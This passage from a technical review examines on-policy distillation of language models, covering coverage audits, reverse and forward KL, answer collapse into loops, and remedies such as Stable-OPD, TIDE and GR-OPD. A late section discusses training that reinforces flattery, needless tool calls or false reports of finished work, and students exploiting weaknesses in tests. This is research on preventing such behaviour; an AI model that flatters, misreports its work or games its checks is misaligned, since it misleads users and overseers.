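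At first, the 256 attempts seemed to show some new abilities, because each trained student had solved five AIME problems that the untrained one had not. Cui and colleagues gave the untrained student another 768 attempts at each of these and checked the reasoning by hand:

| What the check found | JustRL | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained student solved the problem in the extra attempts | 2 | 5 |
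| The grading program had missed a correct solution by the untrained student | 2 | 0 |
| The untrained student had no solution, but the trained student's reasoning was invalid | 1 | 0 |

By the final count, the untrained student had solved every problem that either trained student had. It solved 73 of the 90 problems, and the trained students solved 65 and 63 of those 73.

### A search in one direction

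The difference between 73 and 65 doesn't show that training made the student lose abilities. Only the untrained student got extra attempts, and only on problems where it was behind, so the eight problems that the JustRL-trained student missed were never retried. The hand checks could likewise only add problems to the untrained student's total or remove them from the trained student's. The 73 also combines the results of both audits.

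Cui and colleagues chose this design deliberately and explain its limitations. They claimed that training had added no new solvable problems, which a single surviving counterexample would have refuted. More attempts by the trained students could not have settled this. They treat 73 as an upper bound for the untrained student under their procedure, and the trained students' totals as lower bounds. They also say that the audit doesn't establish that the models can produce the same set of solutions.

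Lucky guesses are another difficulty. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a student that guessed evenly among them would have a 23% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. The researchers hand-checked the solutions found in the extra attempts, but not the solutions to problems that the untrained student had apparently solved in its first 256. If any of those were lucky guesses, the student may have learned to solve those problems only through training.

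The choice of teachers also made the student less likely to gain new abilities. Both teachers were versions of this student after further reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work finding that reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among solutions a model could already reach. If that is true of these two teachers, they could teach the student little that it could not already do. A teacher with a different training history would be a harder test of the claim.

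### Do other experiments agree?

Wang and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion with teachers that were not versions of the student. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base under several larger Qwen3 models and gave each student up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The distilled students did clearly better than the original model up to about 64 attempts, after which the original model began to catch up. They call the method an "exploration catalyst" that does not raise the limit of what the student can do.

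*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) gives more mixed evidence. It used Qwen3-8B to teach students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, with 32 or 48 attempts per problem. In all 27 combinations of training method, student size and benchmark, the trained student's accuracy on a single attempt stayed below the share of problems the untrained student solved at least once across its attempts. This is a weak test of new ability, because a student could learn to solve new problems and still score lower with one attempt than it did before training with 32 or 48. Stronger evidence is that problems the student had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of the gain in accuracy.

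Coverage usually changed little, with one large exception. The 4-billion-parameter student, trained to reason at length, went from solving 40% of the AIME 2026 problems at least once (12 problems) to solving 70% (21 problems). The two smaller students lost more problems than they gained under the same method, partly because they stopped finishing their answers. There was also an apparent exception on school-level word problems, where the smallest student's coverage rose from 74.5% to 94.5% when it learned to write its answer in a form the grader could find.

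The Qwen3 developers had also reported a gain in coverage. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports that distillation raised the Qwen3 student's pass@64 in mathematics, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point left it unchanged.

These gains might disappear with more attempts. If training raises a student's success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in 48 attempts rises from 38% to 99%. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained student would almost certainly solve it too.

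### New, or only more probable?

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so strictly no answer is new to it. Sampling can show only that an answer is rare. If a student fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%.

One AIME problem that appeared in both audits shows how much the results depend on luck. In the JustRL audit, the grading program found no correct answer in the untrained student's 1,024 attempts, though a hand check found one it had missed. In the DeepScaleR audit, the program accepted one of the extra attempts.

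For practical purposes, an answer that a student would give once in ten billion attempts is new if training makes it common. On-policy distillation can in principle make such an answer common, because the teacher scores each step separately. Suppose a solution needs ten unusual choices in a row, and the student makes each one 10% of the time. It would find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. But it makes the first choice in one attempt out of ten, and the teacher can give that choice a positive advantage even if the rest of the answer is wrong. As the first choice becomes more common, the student reaches the second more often. Once the student makes each choice 90% of the time, it finds the whole solution in 35% of its attempts.

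Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers would have no reward to learn from here, because the student would not reach a correct answer in any realistic number of attempts. Distillation needs only that the student makes each choice in the answer often enough for it to be sampled, and that the teacher favours that choice after the student's own text. Distillation can therefore teach the student to produce such answers just by raising the probability of tokens it already sometimes chooses.

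### Teachers with newly trained abilities

If distillation added nothing new, it might seem not to matter whether the teacher had learned anything the student lacked. *Rethinking* found that it matters a great deal. The researchers compared ordinary teachers with versions of the same teachers after further reinforcement learning in mathematics:

| Student | Ordinary teacher | Teacher after reinforcement learning |
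|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B trained further on about 57,000 problems |

The ordinary teachers scored higher than their students but barely improved them. The further-trained teachers produced much larger gains and closed a larger share of the gap between student and teacher. The researchers conclude that a teacher needs "new knowledge" beyond what the student saw in training, and that a higher score alone doesn't show that the teacher has it.

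Their reverse experiment supports this. JustRL-1.5B lost its gains from reinforcement learning whether its teacher was its own weaker earlier version or the slightly stronger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the two training curves were almost indistinguishable. The researchers infer that the two teachers gave nearly the same next-token probabilities on the student's text. The larger model's advantage in mathematics evidently didn't show up in those probabilities in a form the student could use.

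These results measure average accuracy over 16 attempts, so they don't contradict the coverage audit. A student's average can rise or fall solely because it changes how often it produces correct solutions it could already reach. JustRL-1.5B's drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model lost any ability.

It is also unclear what the "new knowledge" consists of. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, checked whether it is simply the ability to solve more of the training problems. For each pair of teachers, they collected 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved and 7,000 that both had failed, judging by one attempt each. They trained students on each set and tested them on six other sets of contest problems:

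| Student and teacher | Accuracy before | After training on problems both teachers solved | After training on problems both teachers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, taught by JustRL-1.5B | 25.5% | 29.9% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, taught by DeepSeek 7B | 25.5% | 24.9% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught by Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 13.0% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught by Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 13.2% | 14.2% |

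The students learned as much from problems the teacher got wrong as from problems it got right. They must therefore have learned something more general about how to reason, rather than correct solutions to particular problems.

Yang and colleagues propose that students learn where to keep several lines of reasoning open and where to commit to one. To test this, they built artificial teachers that combined one model's pattern of certainty with another model's ranking of tokens. A successful teacher's pattern of certainty was enough on its own to improve the student. A student could benefit from this even if it already had every line of reasoning it needs, which would fit the coverage audit well.

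### New skills and new facts

Contest problems are a poor test of whether a student has learned something new, because nobody knows everything the model saw in its earlier training. Tang and Yang avoided this problem by inventing the facts and the skill they tested. Each "fact" was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a student could only memorise it. The "skill" was combining the results of seven lookups in the right order. At the start, the students knew 20 tables and could work through a chain, where each step uses the previous result. But they almost never solved a tree, where the student has to work out separate branches before joining them.

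Some teachers were trained on trees and others on five extra tables, then distilled with reverse KL into students from three model families, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. On tree shapes that neither the teacher nor the student had practised, students averaged 79.1%, compared with 0.72% when the teacher was a copy of the untrained student. This is the clearest evidence that on-policy distillation can teach something new in the practical sense. The students already knew every fact and could carry out every step, so the training had to change only the order of the steps.

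The extra tables transferred much less well. Students answered 13.1% of questions about them correctly, and 32 attempts per question raised this only to 15.7%. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL made a large difference, even when the student still wrote all the training text:

| Questions about new tables | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.95% | 54.10% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.95% | 94.10% |

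Tang and Yang attribute this to reverse KL giving almost no weight to tokens to which the student assigns very low probability. A student that doesn't know a fact gives the right answer almost no probability, so reverse KL barely penalises the omission.

These percentages understate how much the students learned, because each question required four digits and one wrong digit made the whole answer wrong. If the errors were independent, Qwen3-4B's score of 10.95% under reverse KL means that it got about 58% of the digits right, compared with 86% under forward KL. The student learned a good part of the tables under reverse KL, perhaps because there are only ten digits and it sometimes gave the right one a reasonable probability.

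Ordinary facts have far more possible answers, and the student learned none of them through distillation with reverse KL. Tang and Yang fine-tuned a teacher on 809 questions about things that became public in 2026, until it answered 84.6% of them correctly. When they distilled it into Qwen3-4B using the same questions, the student's accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. Distillation from a second teacher, trained on competition mathematics, raised the student's score on 201 unfamiliar problems from 35 correct to 48. Part of that gain could be chance, since distillation from the teacher trained on recent facts also raised the mathematics score, to 39, although that teacher was worse at mathematics than the student.

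## Which changes to training keep bad behaviour from being reinforced?

Masking truncated answers let a collapsing student recover, but it does not address bad answers that end normally. Other remedies change the text the student learns from, how the software uses the teacher's scores, or the credit each token receives. Some add an outside check for correct answers.

### Adding complete solutions

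Stable-OPD, a method from Luo and colleagues, keeps runaway answers from filling a whole batch. The student writes four answers to each problem, and the teacher scores them as usual. The software adds one complete, correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and trains the student to predict it token by token. It also penalises the student for moving away from its starting version:

loss = distillation loss + λ × prediction loss on the written solution + β × reverse KL to the starting model

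The paper's summary reports an average improvement of 7.2%. This means 7.2 percentage points, and it applies only to the smaller of two students:

| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 46,000 written solutions | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary distillation | 28.9% | 43.8% |
| Stable-OPD | 36.1% | 47.6% |

Both distilled versions first learned from 33,000 of the written solutions and then practised on the other 13,000 problems. Ordinary distillation did worse than continuing to train on the written solutions, so part of Stable-OPD's lead over ordinary distillation comes from avoiding the damage that ordinary distillation does.

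With a different teacher, the smaller student scored 28.0% under ordinary distillation, 29.7% with the drift penalty, and 35.7% with both the penalty and the written solutions. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the solutions. They teach mathematics, contain no loops and show the student how to stop, so their success is consistent with nearly every explanation of the collapse. A strong model must also write the solutions, and a program must check them.

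### Penalising drift

He and colleagues, who distilled the specialist in mathematical proofs, tested a drift penalty separately from a change to stop tokens. Their student was Intern-S2-Preview:

| Training | Score on proofs | Truncated answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | – |
| Distillation, ignoring the advantages of end markers | 38.1% | Rose sharply late in training |
| Distillation with a drift penalty | 38.5% | Nearly none |
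| Both changes | 44.5% | – |

Penalties on end markers therefore can't explain all the growth in this run. The teacher itself tends to write extremely long answers, which may explain some of the rest.

The penalty's coefficient was 0.5, which is 500 times the value Cui and colleagues used. A penalty this strong also preserves bad behaviour the student started with. If the starting student shows a behaviour 5% of the time and the teacher 0.1%, the optimal student under a reverse-KL penalty of 0.5 still shows it 0.37% of the time, nearly four times the teacher's rate. Too strong a penalty can limit learning as well. With GLM-4.7-Flash as the student, proof scores were 37.2%, 39.7% and 38.0% at coefficients of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2, though differences this small may be noise.

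### Limiting extreme penalties

The method in *Mismatch Matters*, called TIDE, changes the use of the scores in two ways. First, it finds the 20% of tokens in a batch with the most negative advantages and replaces each advantage *a* with:

h(a) = 2 × (e^(a/2) − 1)

| Teacher advantage | Value used in training |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.098 |
| −1 | −0.79 |
| −6.7 | −1.93 |
| −22 | −2.00 |

Small penalties barely change, and no penalty can exceed 2. Before tokens are selected, the average update with these values reduces the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

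Second, TIDE selects the 20% of positions where the student most neglects the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, and trains the student directly on the teacher's probabilities for those tokens, as in the earlier test of neglected tokens. Positions that neither step selects don't affect the update.

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 6.9% to 20.3%. (The paper's text gives 20.20% in one place, but its tables give 20.34%.) The share of answers without a boxed result fell from 65.5% to 5.4%. The parts contributed differently:

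| Version | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 6.9% | 22,400 |
| Largest penalties only, unbounded | 14.6% | 29,700 |
| Largest penalties only, bounded | 18.6% | 23,600 |
| Teacher's preferred tokens only | 18.3% | 13,900 |
| Both parts of TIDE | 20.3% | 7,300 |

Bounding the penalties made the student more accurate but left its answers about as long as under ordinary distillation. The answers became much shorter only when training also supplied the teacher's preferred tokens. When the researchers gave this addition a quarter of its usual weight, accuracy stayed at 20.1% but answers averaged 26,900 tokens, a difference that tracking accuracy alone would have missed.

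This pattern fits the stop-token explanation. The student's end marker can receive a penalty of −22, which TIDE reduces to −2. TIDE's second part can also teach the student the teacher's end marker. A run with matching stop tokens would show how much of the benefit remains. For the well-matched pair with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, TIDE added only one percentage point.

TIDE needs 16 teacher probabilities at every position instead of one, and it relies on the teacher's preferences there being sound. Once a loop is established, the teacher and student agree, so TIDE has little to correct.

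### Checking whether the answer is right

Distillation discourages a correct solution when the teacher assigns a low probability to the route the student took, and it leaves a mistake alone or even encourages it when the teacher assigns that mistake a high probability.

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, use a program that checks answers to filter out both cases. For each answer, the software adds up the log-probabilities under the teacher and under the student, then decides whether to train on it:

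| Answer | More probable under the teacher | Less probable under the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Train | Skip |
| Wrong | Skip | Train |

They distilled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into one of 1.5 billion. With answers limited to about 1,000 tokens, the student's average accuracy over six benchmarks was 46.9%, compared with 44.0% under ordinary distillation. With a limit of about 8,000, it was 53.7%, compared with 50.9%. (The paper's text gives this second difference as 6.8 points, but it is 2.8.) Training made the student worse at following instructions, though less so than ordinary distillation did, and its answers still grew longer.

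The filter compares each answer with others to the same problem, so "correct" in the table means better than the group's average. If every answer in a group is correct, none is above average, and the formula treats them all as wrong. The software then trains only on the correct answers to which the teacher assigns a lower probability.

It can also let loops through. The earlier example of a loop with 20 very improbable opening tokens has a total advantage of about −108. The response is wrong and less probable under the teacher than under the student, so the software trains on it just as ordinary distillation would.

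#### Filtering single tokens

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, apply the same idea to each token. They train only on tokens with a positive teacher advantage in correct answers and tokens with a negative teacher advantage in wrong ones, which excludes roughly half of all tokens.

With a rule that removes some tokens from training, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 49.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.8% under ordinary distillation. When the researchers trained only on the tokens the rule removes, accuracy was 44.6%. The benefit therefore comes from which tokens are kept, not from training on fewer of them. Answers still grew more than fourfold, from about 1,600 to 6,700 tokens.

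The rule protects against loops less than it seems to. In the earlier example, the teacher copies a line more confidently than the student, so copying has an advantage of +0.10 and leaving the loop has −2.30. If every answer from that point ends up wrong, the rule removes the bonus for copying but keeps the penalty for leaving. Relative to the average at that prefix, copying's advantage falls only from +0.24 to +0.23. The rule helps more if leaving the loop sometimes leads to a correct answer, because it removes the penalty in those cases.

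The gains in both studies show that conflicts between teacher and checker affect accuracy. They give little evidence about what starts a collapse, because ordinary distillation also improved the students in these experiments.

### Weighting suggestions by whether they help the student

Even a good suggestion from the teacher can hurt a student that can't carry it out. Suppose a student solves a geometry problem 40% of the time when it uses coordinates and 10% of the time when it uses a symmetry argument. The teacher usually uses symmetry and almost always succeeds. Training the student towards symmetry makes it fail more often, at least until it learns to complete the argument.

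Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, therefore weight each suggested token by how much it helps the current student:

benefit of a token = student's chance of success after writing it − student's chance of success from the same prefix without the suggestion

Measuring this directly would require new rollouts for every suggestion at every position. The researchers instead estimate the weighted objective from the answers the student has already written. With p for the student's probability of a token and q for the teacher's, each position contributes:

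relative reward × [(q/p) × log p(token written) − average of log p over the teacher's choices]

The relative reward is the answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same problem. The factor q/p corrects for the student choosing the tokens, so that on average each token counts as often as it would if the teacher were choosing. The software caps this factor at 4.

If an answer does better than the others, the update makes its tokens more probable, especially those the teacher also favours, and makes the teacher's alternatives less probable. If it does worse, both effects reverse. The researchers prove that a small idealised update can't lower the student's expected reward. Ordinary forward-KL distillation has no such guarantee, even with a separate reward for correct answers. They construct a two-step task in which the teacher is better than the student, yet a small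 update towards the combined objective makes the student worse.

In another test, they replaced one token in each of 512 student answers with the teacher's most probable token, at the position where the two models disagreed most, and let the student finish the answer. After the replacement, 9.6% of the answers went from wrong to right and 9.8% went from right to wrong. Some answers may have changed only because the student rewrote the rest, but the result doesn't suggest that the teacher's most probable token usually helps.

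The weighted method had these effects on AIME 2024:

| Student and teacher | Ordinary distillation | Weighted by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught by Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught by itself with the solution | 15.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, taught by itself with the solution | 41.7% | 52.1% |

The gains are largest where the teacher has seen the solution. Such a teacher can penalise expressions of doubt that the student may need, and the weighting can protect those expressions if they help the student succeed. The methods also used different sampling settings, so the weighting may not account for all of the difference between them. In one biology test, the weighted method scored lower, 32% against 44%, but that test had only 50 questions.

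The method needs no extra rollouts, but it does need the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary and a reliable way to mark answers.

### Giving credit to whole answers

GR-OPD is the whole-answer method of Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier. An answer's score is the average of its advantages, discounted by γ, and all its tokens receive the same credit:

credit = [score − group average + λ × group average] / standard deviation of the group's scores

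Suppose four answers score −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. With λ = 0, the first two receive positive credit and the last two receive negative credit. With λ = 1, all four receive negative credit.

When the researchers trained directly on the scores, without removing the group average, the answers of all five students grew towards the length limit, and the verified reward fell after a brief rise. Their explanation is that the shared part of the score includes differences in style and reasoning that a student can't absorb. Dividing by length may also contribute, because a penalty shared by all answers is then larger per token in a short answer. Removing the group average removes most of the pressure towards longer answers.

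The final method used γ = 0.99 and a λ of 0 or 0.25, depending on the pair:

| Teacher and student | Ordinary distillation | GR-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B | 34.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with long reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with long reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 10.1% | 24.5% |

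GR-OPD succeeded in the last two pairs, where ordinary distillation collapsed. This also fits the stop-token explanation, because under GR-OPD a stop token no longer receives its own penalty. In a 500-token answer, a penalty of −22 on the last token lowers the answer's score by only about 0.0015.

Like any future credit, whole-answer credit can make loops more attractive. How much depends on γ. The table compares an ordinary answer, with an advantage of −0.3 at every token, with two answers that loop until they reach 8,192 tokens:

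| Answer | Score at γ = 1 | Score at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | −0.300 | −0.300 |
| Loop after 20 very improbable tokens | −0.013 | −0.911 |
| Loop after 300 ordinary tokens | −0.012 | −0.285 |

With γ = 1, both loops score far better than the ordinary answer. With γ = 0.99, the first loop scores much worse, because its bad opening carries 18% of the weight, but the second still scores slightly better than the ordinary answer. If the group's other scores are close together, dividing by the standard deviation can turn this small difference into a substantial reward.

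GR-OPD restores only part of the future credit that ordinary distillation leaves out, which is safer than restoring all of it. It also needs several answers per problem and a separate choice of λ for each student-teacher pair. In the pair where Qwen3-4B reasons at length, even λ = 0.15 made rewards fall and answers grow rapidly longer.

### Answers that are fluent but unwanted

Most of these experiments looked for wrong, long or repetitive answers. A polite, complete answer that agrees with a user's false belief would pass many of the same safeguards:

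| Remedy | Long, repetitive answer | Fluent, complete but unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Masking truncated answers | Removes it if it reaches the limit | No effect |
| Stable-OPD | Made loops much rarer in tests | Helps only if the written solutions show better behaviour |
| TIDE | Greatly shortened answers in one pair | Little effect if the teacher also finds the answer probable |
| Reward-gated distillation | Skips it only if the teacher finds it more probable than the student does | Skips it if the checker rejects it and the teacher finds it more probable |
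| Advantage-based distillation | Discourages it if it earns less than other answers | The same |
| GR-OPD | Depends on γ and on where the loop starts | Can reinforce it if the teacher scores it above the others |

When the teacher assigns high probability to a fluent but bad answer, only methods with an outside check can detect the problem, and only if the check covers that kind of behaviour. A program that compares final answers in mathematics won't detect flattery or a needless tool call. A developer would need a separate test for each such behaviour, and the student might learn to exploit weaknesses in that test.

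### Checks before training

A developer can check whether training is likely to reinforce bad behaviour before changing any of the student's parameters. Cui and colleagues used a ranking by average teacher advantage, which needs only a set of student answers and one scoring pass by the teacher. The ranking can also cover flattery, refusals or false reports of finished work if someone labels the answers.

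With immediate credit, a bad ranking is only a warning that training may reinforce bad behaviour, because immediate credit doesn't compare whole answers. A bad ranking matters more for GR-OPD, which does compare them. For GR-OPD, the developer should rank answers to the same prompt by the discounted score that training will use.

Three further measurements are closer to what immediate credit acts on:

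- **Stopping:** At the end of finished answers, compare the probabilities that the two models give to each end marker.
- **Starting:** Find the token where an unwanted behaviour begins and check that the teacher penalises it. If the loss covers only a list of likely tokens, check that the list includes this one.
- **Continuing:** Give the teacher the first part of a bad student answer and count how often it carries on in the same way.

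Developers also need to check the loss itself. He et al., who trained agents to fix software bugs, suspect a flaw in their partial-list loss and trace it to one part of the gradient. This part disappears when a loss covers the full vocabulary, because the changes in probability add up to zero. Over a partial list they may not, and the remainder lowers the probabilities of the listed tokens. A short trial run can reveal such problems if the developer tracks truncation, repetition and the probability of stopping as well as the loss. Each new teacher-student pair needs its own trial, because the same loss that left GLM-4.5-Air repeating itself raised Qwen3.5-9B from 35.9% to 39.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair.
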